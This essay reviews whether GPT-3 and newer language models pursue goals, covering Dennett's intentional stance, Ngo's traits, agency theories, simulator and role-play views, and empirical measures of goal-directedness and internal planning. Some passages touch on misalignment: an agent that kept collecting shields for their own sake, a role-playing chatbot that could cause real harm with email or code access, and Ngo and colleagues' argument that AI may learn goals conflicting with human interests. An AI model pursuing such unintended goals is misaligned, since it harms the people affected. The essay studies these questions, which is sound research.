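Good performance on many kinds of task does not by itself show that a system chooses its outputs for what they lead to. A pocket calculator performs well without choosing its outputs this way, although it can do only one kind of task. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) gives the example of the human visual system, which does very useful cognitive work without being very goal-directed itself. This is a better counterexample because the visual system handles things as varied as faces, traffic and handwriting.

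Success can mislead us even about the goals of a system that learned by acting and being rewarded. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which an AI learned to collect apples in a simple world full of monsters. It also learned to pick up shields, which protected it from attacks. When the researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, so an observer who had concluded that it picked them up to stay safe would have been wrong.

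Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this to mean that the AI had come to want shields for their own sake. Adams's overtrained rats suggest another explanation, that picking up shields had become a habit. Putting a wall in front of the shields could help tell these explanations apart. An AI that wanted shields would look for a way around the wall, while one with a habit might keep walking into it. Either way, the AI's success in the first world was poor evidence that it chose shields as a means to safety.

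Bayes' rule shows how much a success should count:

odds of a goal after the result = odds before × P(result | goal) / P(result | no goal)

GPT-3 solved all 2,000 two-digit additions in the few-shot test. Suppose that a system with the goal of adding correctly would do this 95% of the time, and that a very good text predictor without any goal would do so just as often. The result then doesn't change the odds that GPT-3 has the goal. Success at translation, trivia and analogies doesn't change them either if the predictor would do equally well on those tasks. The variety of tasks is evidence against the idea that GPT-3 had stored its answers, but a good predictor of varied text would also do well on varied tasks.

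The prompt about Mira and the two levers could change the odds that a system is means-end rather than pattern-completing. If a means-end system would switch levers 80% of the time and a pattern-completing one 20% of the time (these numbers are also invented), observing one switch would multiply those odds by four.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to attribute goals to a system without first finding out how it chooses its outputs. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that the thing will do what it was made to do, which is enough for a hammer or an alarm clock. The intentional stance involves treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs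 were true. According to Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this last strategy reliably predicts its behaviour.

A common objection is that almost any behaviour fits some goal. This is easy to prove for the version of the idea that economists use, in which an agent maximises a utility function, a number that measures how good each outcome is. Let π be the rule that a system in fact follows, whatever it is, and let h be a complete history of what happens. Now define

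U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

If a utility function U assigns 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to anything else, the system maximises U perfectly. By this standard, a stone on a beach would count as successfully pursuing the goal of lying there. Ngo similarly objects that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't use the theory of utility maximisation to predict what a powerful AI will do.

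Dennett can reply that attributing a goal must help with prediction, and nobody can predict anything from the utility function U without already knowing the policy π. A goal attribution is worth making only if it is simpler than a list of what the system does and predicts new cases better than an explanation without goals.

The hypothesis that GPT-3 wanted to help its users does badly by this standard. It predicts that GPT-3 would respond to a request for a story about a frog with a story, but GPT-3 wrote more requests. It also doesn't explain why GPT-3 would call a review positive because the last few reviews in the prompt were positive. The hypothesis that GPT-3 continued text in likely ways explains the extra requests easily and the repeated labels fairly well, without attributing a goal to GPT-3.

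*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay, argues that the physical and design stances are not enough for language models, because knowing about their graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone get useful answers from them. This is true of graphics cards, but the design stance also includes the fact that a base model continues documents. Knowing that was very useful in 2020, for example when Brown and colleagues wanted news articles instead of tweets. The argument is stronger for instruction-tuned models, because asking them for what one wants usually works.

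Ngo also worries that Dennett's approach requires knowledge we don't have about huge neural networks. We can predict people from their goals because we already know roughly what they want. He adds that a system can try to achieve something without taking the best actions. GPT-3 might therefore be trying to stack blocks and failing because it plans badly, and we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone. He concludes that we need to examine how a system thinks.

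Evan Hubinger and colleagues propose counting a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo finds this promising but doubts that anyone can say what a human brain explicitly represents. The definition also doesn't distinguish planners from much simpler processes such as gradient descent.

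### Ngo's six traits

Ngo's own approach is to list abilities that make a system goal-directed. Each comes in degrees, and he presents the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition. He didn't score GPT-3 on it, but the results in the earlier sections allow a rough attempt:

| Trait | What it involves | Evidence about GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there | The 2020 paper has no test of this |
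| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | Did far worse than GPT-4 on block-stacking puzzles |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | Some sign of it in the treasure game, but ignored which substance caused which in the wine-cask story |
| Scale | Taking account of effects far away or far in the future | Didn't explore a slot machine more when it had more plays left |
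| Coherence | Working as a whole towards a single plan | Adopted different opinions in different prompts |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | Adapted to new tasks, but the few-shot tests never changed anything halfway through |

(The results on treasure, wine and slot machines come from Binz and Schulz's "Davinci", which may have been an instruction-tuned model.)

GPT-3 scores low on Ngo's list of six traits, but several of the low scores reflect missing tests rather than failures. The list is still useful because it separates abilities that people often treat as one. Ngo judges that a calculator probably has none of the traits, while a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it routes drivers around traffic jams. So GPT-3 could contain far more knowledge than a navigator and still select its outputs less for their consequences.

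Ngo thinks such a gap could persist in much better models. He can imagine language models that have none of the six traits but answer questions no human can. He argues that agency consists of abilities that a system develops only if its training selects for them, rather than simply emerging from intelligence. We find it natural to link understanding the world with changing it because our ancestors survived by acting on what they knew. He also uses Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines and vice versa, to suggest that it may be easier to build an AI that does science than one that has desires.

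He also gives reasons to doubt this. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to achieve goals in an open-ended world, and an AI might need similar training to excel at intellectual work. Companies will also want AIs that can work out for themselves how to do a job, so they have an incentive to train for agency.

Later progress on planning puzzles weakly supports Ngo's view that the training is what counts. The models that now solve these puzzles have had a lot of further training, but they also differ from GPT-3 in size, data and the amount of reasoning they write.

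### Reinforcement learning and degrees of agency

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Their outputs affect what they encounter next and how much reward they get, and they learn to produce outputs that lead to more reward. If they also use a model of their environment to search ahead, he thinks it is reasonable to say they act for reasons.

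The base model GPT-3 doesn't meet Butlin's conditions for minimal agency, because it was trained only to predict text that people had already written. It is harder to say whether its instruction-tuned successors meet them. The reward model scored only the text of an answer, so this training could not teach them to pursue effects on the world. Within an answer, however, an early word affects which later words make sense, and the score for the whole answer can reinforce the early word. The training therefore selected words partly for their effects on later words in the answer.

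A system with minimal agency can also fail an outcome-devaluation test, as Adams's overtrained rats did. In Butlin's account, searching ahead comes closest to means-end behaviour.

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), prefers to describe a system's agency as a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and how well it can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. GPT-3 would score very low for direct effects on the world, since it only produced text for somebody else to use. Its goal-directedness would be hard to score without tests like the one with Mira.

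Whether agency comes in degrees is controversial. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), John Symons and Syed Abumusab argue that treating agency as a matter of dimensions and degrees is more fruitful for AI ethics than looking for a threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want to keep a threshold, because we trust agents like ourselves in ways that we don't trust machines. On their account, an agent's actions both depend on and change its history, its environment and the ways it can interact with that environment. They conclude that current language models are not agents, but that adding memory and tools might make them agents.

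For interpreting GPT-3's few-shot results, it is better to treat agency as a matter of degree than to set a threshold for it. A researcher can then test planning or sensitivity to outcomes separately, without deciding whether the whole system counts as an agent. A threshold may still be useful for deciding whom to trust with a job.

### The case against language models as agents

The most demanding criteria here come from Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*. They belong to a tradition that explains minds by starting from living bodies, and they require three things of an agent:

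- **Individuality:** it produces or maintains itself and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** things can go well or badly for it, by standards that come from its own way of existing.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its interactions with the environment, and regulates them by those standards.

The model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad. By swimming towards the sugar, it acts to keep itself going.

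ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it. It fails the normativity condition because people imposed its standard of error, the loss function, from outside, and it has nothing at stake when it makes a mistake. It mostly fails the asymmetry condition because it does nothing until a prompt arrives, though Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a model comes a little closer to meeting this condition when it uses its own output to steer what it does next.

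They also distinguish actions, which have a purpose for the one who performs them, from operations, which an observer can describe as means to an end. A language model's output is "purpose-structured" because the model learned from text by people with purposes. This describes the worked solutions in chain-of-thought prompting well. A reader sees "23 − 20 = 3" as a step toward the next one, whether or not the model wrote it for that purpose.

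But the three conditions have little to do with whether GPT-3 chose means to an end. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver also fails them, because it depended on people to maintain it and give it goals. Yet it chose each step to reduce a difference between its current state and its goal. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably say that it only carried out operations. That may be a sensible way to use the word "agent", but it doesn't distinguish a program that works out what an action will achieve from one that copies the last line.

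They acknowledge that other theories of mind would lead to a different conclusion. If having a mind means representing the world and drawing inferences from those representations, language models can easily count as agents.

### Replies from philosophers who attribute goals

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give one reason to go further than the sceptics and attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Models sometimes invent a new name and use it for a new thing. If a model has beliefs, desires and intentions, this is easy to explain, because the model itself can intend the name to refer to that thing. It is harder to explain if models only transmit meaning, as a photocopier does. Even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from the human texts behind it, but it's hard to see whose earlier text could give the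 new name its meaning.

The argument that GPT-3 had desires appeals to interpretationism, a family of views, including Dennett's, on which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The system does not need a particular part corresponding to each belief, and it need not be conscious or especially intelligent. An interpretationist can therefore accept that GPT-3 computed probabilities and still say that it had desires, just as a person has desires even though her brain works by neurons firing.

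Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar connection between meaning and intention. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that the models' outputs are therefore meaningless. So the new names give people a reason to attribute intentions if they are already sure that the names refer to something, but anyone sure that there are no intentions has a reason to deny that the names refer.

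Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask for more than well-explained behaviour. They examine whether models have internal representations and dispositions to act on them. Drawing on interpretability research, they argue that models meet key conditions for representation under several philosophical theories, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. Those dispositions are what matter for goals, and the original GPT-3's few-shot answers provide little evidence of them, since it could only write.

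The case for attributing desires is strongest for systems built around a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents, which keep lists of sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires and plans. A program feeds these sentences to the model, which writes a plan, and the program carries it out. In one example, each character in a simulated town called Smallville has a written backstory with goals, remembers what happens to it, and revises its plans during the day. If someone edited a character's goals, its plans should change accordingly, which would make such an agent a good candidate for passing an outcome-devaluation test.

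Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to the idea that language agents really have beliefs and desires, but their main argument requires only that the agents behave as if they do. They think Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from a desired return, has nothing like human beliefs and desires. GPT-3 by itself also had no stored list of goals or plans, so their reasons for taking language agents seriously don't apply to it.

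### Whose goal is it?

Even where a goal explains a model's output, it might not be the model's goal. Suppose a user asks for a chapter of a thriller in which Viktor, a burglar, has ten minutes to open a safe. The user only wants to learn how to open safes. The model writes that Viktor picks the wrong drill and has to hide when the guard comes back.

| Who might have the goal | What they want | Does the wrong drill help? |
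|---|---|---|
| Viktor | To open the safe | No |
| The kind of writer who would produce this text | To keep readers in suspense | Yes |
| The user | To learn how to open safes | No |
| The model | Unknown | Unknown |

The writer's goal best explains the output, although no such writer exists. A model trained on many thrillers can predict that a burglar will not open the safe at the first attempt. To do this, it needs to keep track of both what the burglar wants and what the writer wants from him.

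Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claims that a model sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever would have written the text so far, and that this inference then shapes what the model writes. People wrote most of the training text for some purpose, so a model that can guess the purpose will predict the text better.

Andreas illustrates this with a made-up encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about the authors. A simple readout of the network's internal state after five statements identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for authors who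 believe A, the network wrote statements from A 89% of the time.

The network as a whole believed neither set, because its articles contradicted one another. Andreas says it clearly isn't an agent with something to communicate, although it can imitate one. His evidence about goals in real models is less direct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet mostly answer wrongly, a prompt that introduced the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions.

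So the answers depended on what sort of person seemed to be writing, and perhaps on what that person wanted. The second claim is less certain because professors and conspiracy theorists also write in different styles, and a model could continue the style without representing a wish to be truthful. One could isolate the effect of the goal by keeping the professor and changing only what she is trying to do, for example by having her write false answers for a quiz.

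In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues published soon after GPT-3 came out, Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, pointed out that the model has no coherent identity across contexts. If the prompt introduces Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 calls itself Sarah and praises science. If it introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 calls itself Bob and agrees with him. David Chalmers wrote in the same collection that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent" and compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. He also suggested that it might be an engine that drives other agents, in which case we should look for agency in those agents.

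*Simulators* (2022), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, turned this into a general account of base models. It compares a model like GPT-3 to a simulator and the characters in its text to what the simulator simulates. A simulator that simulates a chess player who wants to win doesn't itself want to win, and can just as easily simulate one who wants to lose. On this account, GPT-3 could produce text in the voice of agents with almost any goal because it was trained only to predict text.

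In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds apply a similar idea to chatbots. In their example, a chatbot playing a guessing game says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person would have had one object in mind from the start, while the chatbot only had to stay consistent with what it had said. Likewise, a chatbot that appears to have a secret plan may not have settled on one.

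The idea that a chatbot is only playing a part doesn't justify dismissing goals altogether, for two reasons. First, Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a chatbot playing someone fighting for survival could still do real harm if it can send emails or run programs. Second, playing a part is harder to distinguish from having a goal if the part never changes. Instruction-tuned models play a helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, and an interpretationist may say that whatever the assistant reliably tries to do is what the system wants. Chalmers seems more open to this view than he was in 2020. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers notes that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct.

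Researchers can test how stable these wants are. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), language models played games about dividing money with another player. Most models preferred equal splits, but they moved towards keeping more when the researchers removed the social setting from the prompt, or when they added a vector to the model's internal state, as Todd and colleagues had done to make GPT-J produce opposites. People also become less generous when a game feels less social, so a preference doesn't have to survive every change of wording to be real. But the less of it survives, the more sense it makes to attribute it to the character that the prompt suggests, as with GPT-3, which switched sides about science as soon as it was called Bob.

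### Is predicting text the model's goal?

GPT-3's training selected only for better predictions, which doesn't establish that the model itself has a goal of completing text. Many people would infer such a goal from the training, and Chalmers allowed for it when he wrote that GPT-3 doesn't seem to have goals "beyond completing text".

Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, what someone built or selected it to do well, from the system's own goals. Insects contribute to complex societies through evolved instincts, without knowing what a colony is for. Similarly, training can make a network good at predicting text without making it represent accurate prediction as a goal.

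The two also lead to different behaviour. Suppose that in the training text, a certain sentence is followed by a random seven-digit phone number 70% of the time and by the alphabet 30% of the time. Once the alphabet has started, every letter is nearly certain, so the total prediction error, measured as −log P, is close to zero. Each random digit costs at least ln 10, so the phone number costs at least

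7 × ln 10 ≈ 16.1

Suppose a prompt is followed by a phone number 70% of the time and by the alphabet 30% of the time. GPT-3's training pushes it towards assigning those probabilities. A system with the goal of making as few prediction errors as possible would instead always start the alphabet, because the letters that follow are easy to predict. It might even do so after sentences that have nothing to do with letters.

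During training, the network receives the real next token whatever it predicted, so its prediction can't make the rest of the text easier to predict. Next-token training therefore never rewards an output for its later effects, as it would have to do to favour a goal of predicting well in the future.

When someone uses GPT-3 to write, there is no correct next token to predict, because the text doesn't exist yet. Nothing measures the error, and the weights stay the same. Saying that GPT-3 "wants to complete text" tells us nothing more than saying that it completes text.

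A network trained to predict text may still end up representing some goal as a side effect. Showing this would take evidence about the network beyond its training objective, such as an internal state that represents an outcome and changes the output whenever a different output would bring that outcome about.

### How alignment researchers use these results

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that future AI systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests. It cites the GPT-3 paper as evidence that neural networks are becoming more sample-efficient, meaning that they need fewer examples to do a task, and not as evidence that GPT-3 has goals. Brown and colleagues' results support the claim about sample efficiency well if one counts the examples in the prompt and not the 300 billion tokens of training text.

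Ngo and colleagues use a definition of goals close to Dickinson and Balleine's. They say a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learned separate models of how its environment changes and of how much reward each state gives. Before acting, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to and estimates the total reward.

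Ngo and colleagues cite other papers for language models' ability to write multi-step plans. They also cite Andreas for the claim that models represent the goals of the people they imitate, and Brooks and colleagues for planning by policy iteration. The Brooks paper is weaker support than it appears, since the program around Codex picked the action. Ngo and colleagues also mention later work by von Oswald and colleagues that found objectives inside transformers, though only in the mathematical sense.

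They acknowledge that robust goal-directed behaviour in such models is still "an open and widely researched problem", and say they don't need to take a firm position on how far existing networks have goals. Their argument requires only that goal-directed behaviour become much more common. They expect this because planning uses limited data efficiently and developers will want systems that can do long tasks.

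Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the original GPT-3 having goals. It would be weaker if developers could get most of what they want from systems that answer questions extremely well but never learn to pursue goals, a possibility Ngo raised in 2020.

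## Measuring goal-directedness in later models

Task scores are a poor measure of whether a system pursues goals. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure goal-directedness itself. They tested models much newer than GPT-3, but some of their methods would also work on a base model.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance. They calculate how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

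In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right, and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The supposed goal is a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so the prediction allows for them:

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

β represents how reliably the mouse takes the better option. At β = 0 it flips a coin, and at very high values it never goes wrong. MacDermott and colleagues use the value that fits the behaviour best, which here is ln 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction, minus the same average for a coin flip:

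(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| How often the mouse walks towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither is likely to be an accident. One could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, since a longer game gives more chances to collect evidence.

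This measure would add almost nothing to the 2020 few-shot results. GPT-3 chose the right option for 82.8% of the two-way PIQA questions about practical tasks, which gives a score of 0.23 if the goal is to answer correctly. That score is just its accuracy in other units, and a table of stored correct answers would get the maximum of 0.69. The measure compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random choice does, but the main alternative explanation for GPT-3's answers is pattern completion, which also predicts them far better than chance.

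The result also depends on which outcomes the goal may refer to. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can be defined as taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes other than the actions, and note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

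Their most important result for means-end behaviour is a theorem about intermediate steps. Suppose the mouse's movements affect its survival only through the cheese. If we allow any utility function over these outcomes, the mouse will appear at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards survival. We therefore cannot tell from the score whether the mouse wants cheese for its own sake or as a means to staying alive.

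The theorem no longer applies if something else affects both the choice and the final outcome. Someone who watched the father in Newell and Simon's example on days when his son is healthy and days when his son is ill could learn that the father wants the car battery only for the trip to school.

Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. Measured against the real goal, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they searched over many possible goals instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted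 its path better than the real one.

A goal that fits an AI's behaviour well in one setting may not fit it in another, as with the AI that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment could separate real goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measured goal-directedness without proposing a particular goal. They generated many random goals, worked out a nearly optimal policy for each, and estimated whether a given policy looked more like one of these or like a random one. For language models they had to use a looser analogy. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model, to reduce prediction errors on one token per text, on ten tokens or on all of them. A classifier could tell from the models'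 internal activity which copies had learned from fewer tokens, even on a different set of maths problems. The classifier detected a difference in training, but the experiment doesn't establish that this difference has much to do with pursuing goals.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

A low score on a task may only mean that a system lacks the skill. Everitt and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing a model's performance with the best it could achieve using its own abilities:

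GD = (actual − random) / (attainable with the model's own capabilities − random)

Suppose that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Its towers average 16 cm, choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm, and a model with its skill at measuring could reach 17 cm. Then

GD = (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5

so the model gained half of what its abilities allowed. If it measured so badly that 16 cm was the best it could do, the same towers would give it a score of 1. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

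The difficult part of measuring goal-directedness is finding out what a model could achieve. To do this, Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide naturally into subtasks and tested the subtasks separately. All the tasks involved three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
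| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights beforehand | All of the above |

Each measurement had an error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, but a model could take any number of measurements and average them. In the two tasks that combined planning with building, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.

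For the first task, the researchers took each model's typical errors from the separate height test, added them to the real heights, and simulated a model that always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of these simulated towers is the attainable result in the formula. For the other tasks, they combined the errors from several tests in a similar way.

The study covered eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the closest of these to GPT-3, but it is a chat model with further training, and newer models have since replaced all eight. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough that they could have been due to chance.

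The most common weakness was measuring too little. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them. It evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, which made its towers worse.

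The goal-directedness scores also differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across the four tasks, and this order roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

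The researchers also changed how much the result seemed to matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers after a prompt to "really go for it" and worse ones after a prompt saying that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The second prompt resembles outcome devaluation because it lowers the stated value of success, but it does so for everything the model does rather than for one particular outcome. A model could also write careless answers after "why bother" because careless text is a likely continuation.

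### Can one isolate capability?

The formula assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can also do the whole. If it can't, a missing skill will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked records of the runs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the full task. In three of the four tasks, though, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best.

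The formula could be misleading for an older model such as GPT-3. GPT-3 got 21.3% of arithmetic problems with two operations right, compared with the roughly 90% expected from a model that gets each operation right 95% of the time. If random answers score close to zero, the formula gives 0.213 / 0.90, or about 0.24. This low score doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked goal-directedness, because the model had to combine the two operations without writing anything down.

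The score can also be too high if a model is careless in the separate tests too, because the researchers will then underestimate its abilities. They assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but hard to check. They ruled out one simpler explanation, that models get worse as the text gets longer. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts of a task one by one in a single long conversation than when the models had to organise the same work themselves.

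A model may also have goals besides the one in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model that measures each block once might be pursuing that goal very well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score could therefore mean that a model has no goal, a weak one, or a different one.

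### A maze with a key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and examined its internals. The model saw a complete map of a maze as text, with one token for each square, and chose one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open to densely walled.

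In open grids, every step the model took was on a shortest route to the goal, but in the densest mazes only about two-thirds were. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. These changes alter a maze's appearance but not its difficulty, so the model was probably not relying on familiar layouts or a preferred direction.

The researchers then added a locked door on the way to the goal and a key elsewhere in the maze. Fetching the key was purely a means to getting through the door. The model reached the goal in 100% of runs, and almost 99% of its steps were optimal. However, the prompt explained that if a door blocks the way, the model has to go to the key first, then to the door, which makes the result less impressive. A model could succeed by following this instruction without working out for itself what the key was for.

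Removing the door gives a better test, because the key is then useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This would be a small case of pattern completion interfering with the task. However, the prompt had also just described keys and doors, which might have been enough to draw the model's attention to the key.

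These numbers can also support the opposite conclusion. The model picked up the key every time it was needed and left it alone in 83% of runs when it wasn't, so its behaviour depended heavily on whether the key was useful. Only about 3% of its moves in the version without a door were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance, so the 75% figure is suggestive at best.

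A third maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. Since both routes were optimal, a small bias toward keys would be enough to decide between them. In the version without a door, the model usually did not pick up a key that was out of its way, but an observer who saw only the third maze could easily conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals.

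### Reading a plan from inside the model

Behaviour alone doesn't fully show what a system is trying to do. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may fail because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings, or do what its developers want for other reasons. They therefore trained probes, small networks that predict things such as the goal's position from the numbers inside a larger model. They applied these probes just before the model started its written reasoning and just after it finished.

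Before the reasoning, a probe could identify what was in about 70% of the squares. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it often missed walls. After the reasoning, its accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower. Information about the next move changed in the other direction:

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
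|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of each square | about 75% | about 60% | – |
| The model's next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

The first row compares the same kind of probe before and after reasoning. The researchers also tried to predict longer sequences of moves. Before reasoning, the best probe got the next five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. This suggests that the model had encoded a rough route and then focused on the next step. But random guessing is a weak baseline in a maze, where a path often continues straight for several squares. A fairer baseline would use the direction of the goal and tend to repeat the previous move.

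Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe reconstructed. They take this to mean that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a sensible way to separate ability from aims, and it doesn't require dividing the task into parts. However, the model has only four possible moves and often two are good, so a wrong move will quite often suit a slightly different map by chance.

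A more serious objection is that a model may contain information it doesn't use. To test this, the researchers ran the model on two versions of a maze with the goal or the starting point in different places, and copied its internal activity from one version into the other. Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together did, but this comes close to replacing the maze the model has read.

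The interventions may have failed because the relevant information is spread over many layers, so that changing one leaves the rest intact. Their failure therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use its map. Still, the probing results show only that a trained probe can extract a rough plan from the model, and Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that this plan causes the model's moves.

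### Choosing the rhyme first

Much better evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found signs of the word "rabbit" inside the model before it had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end.

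Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the Plan?* that Anthropic's researchers could also change the model's plan. When they suppressed the internal activity for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. When they inserted the activity for "green", the model ended its line with that word although it doesn't rhyme. The evidence is a few examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

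Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The set includes base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, which makes the study especially relevant to GPT-3. Their method is simple:

1. Record the model's internal activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with, say, "sing", and of many that rhyme with "light".
2. Subtract the first average from the second.
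3. Add the difference, slightly enlarged, to the activity at the end of a new line that rhymes with "sing".
4. Let the model write the next line.

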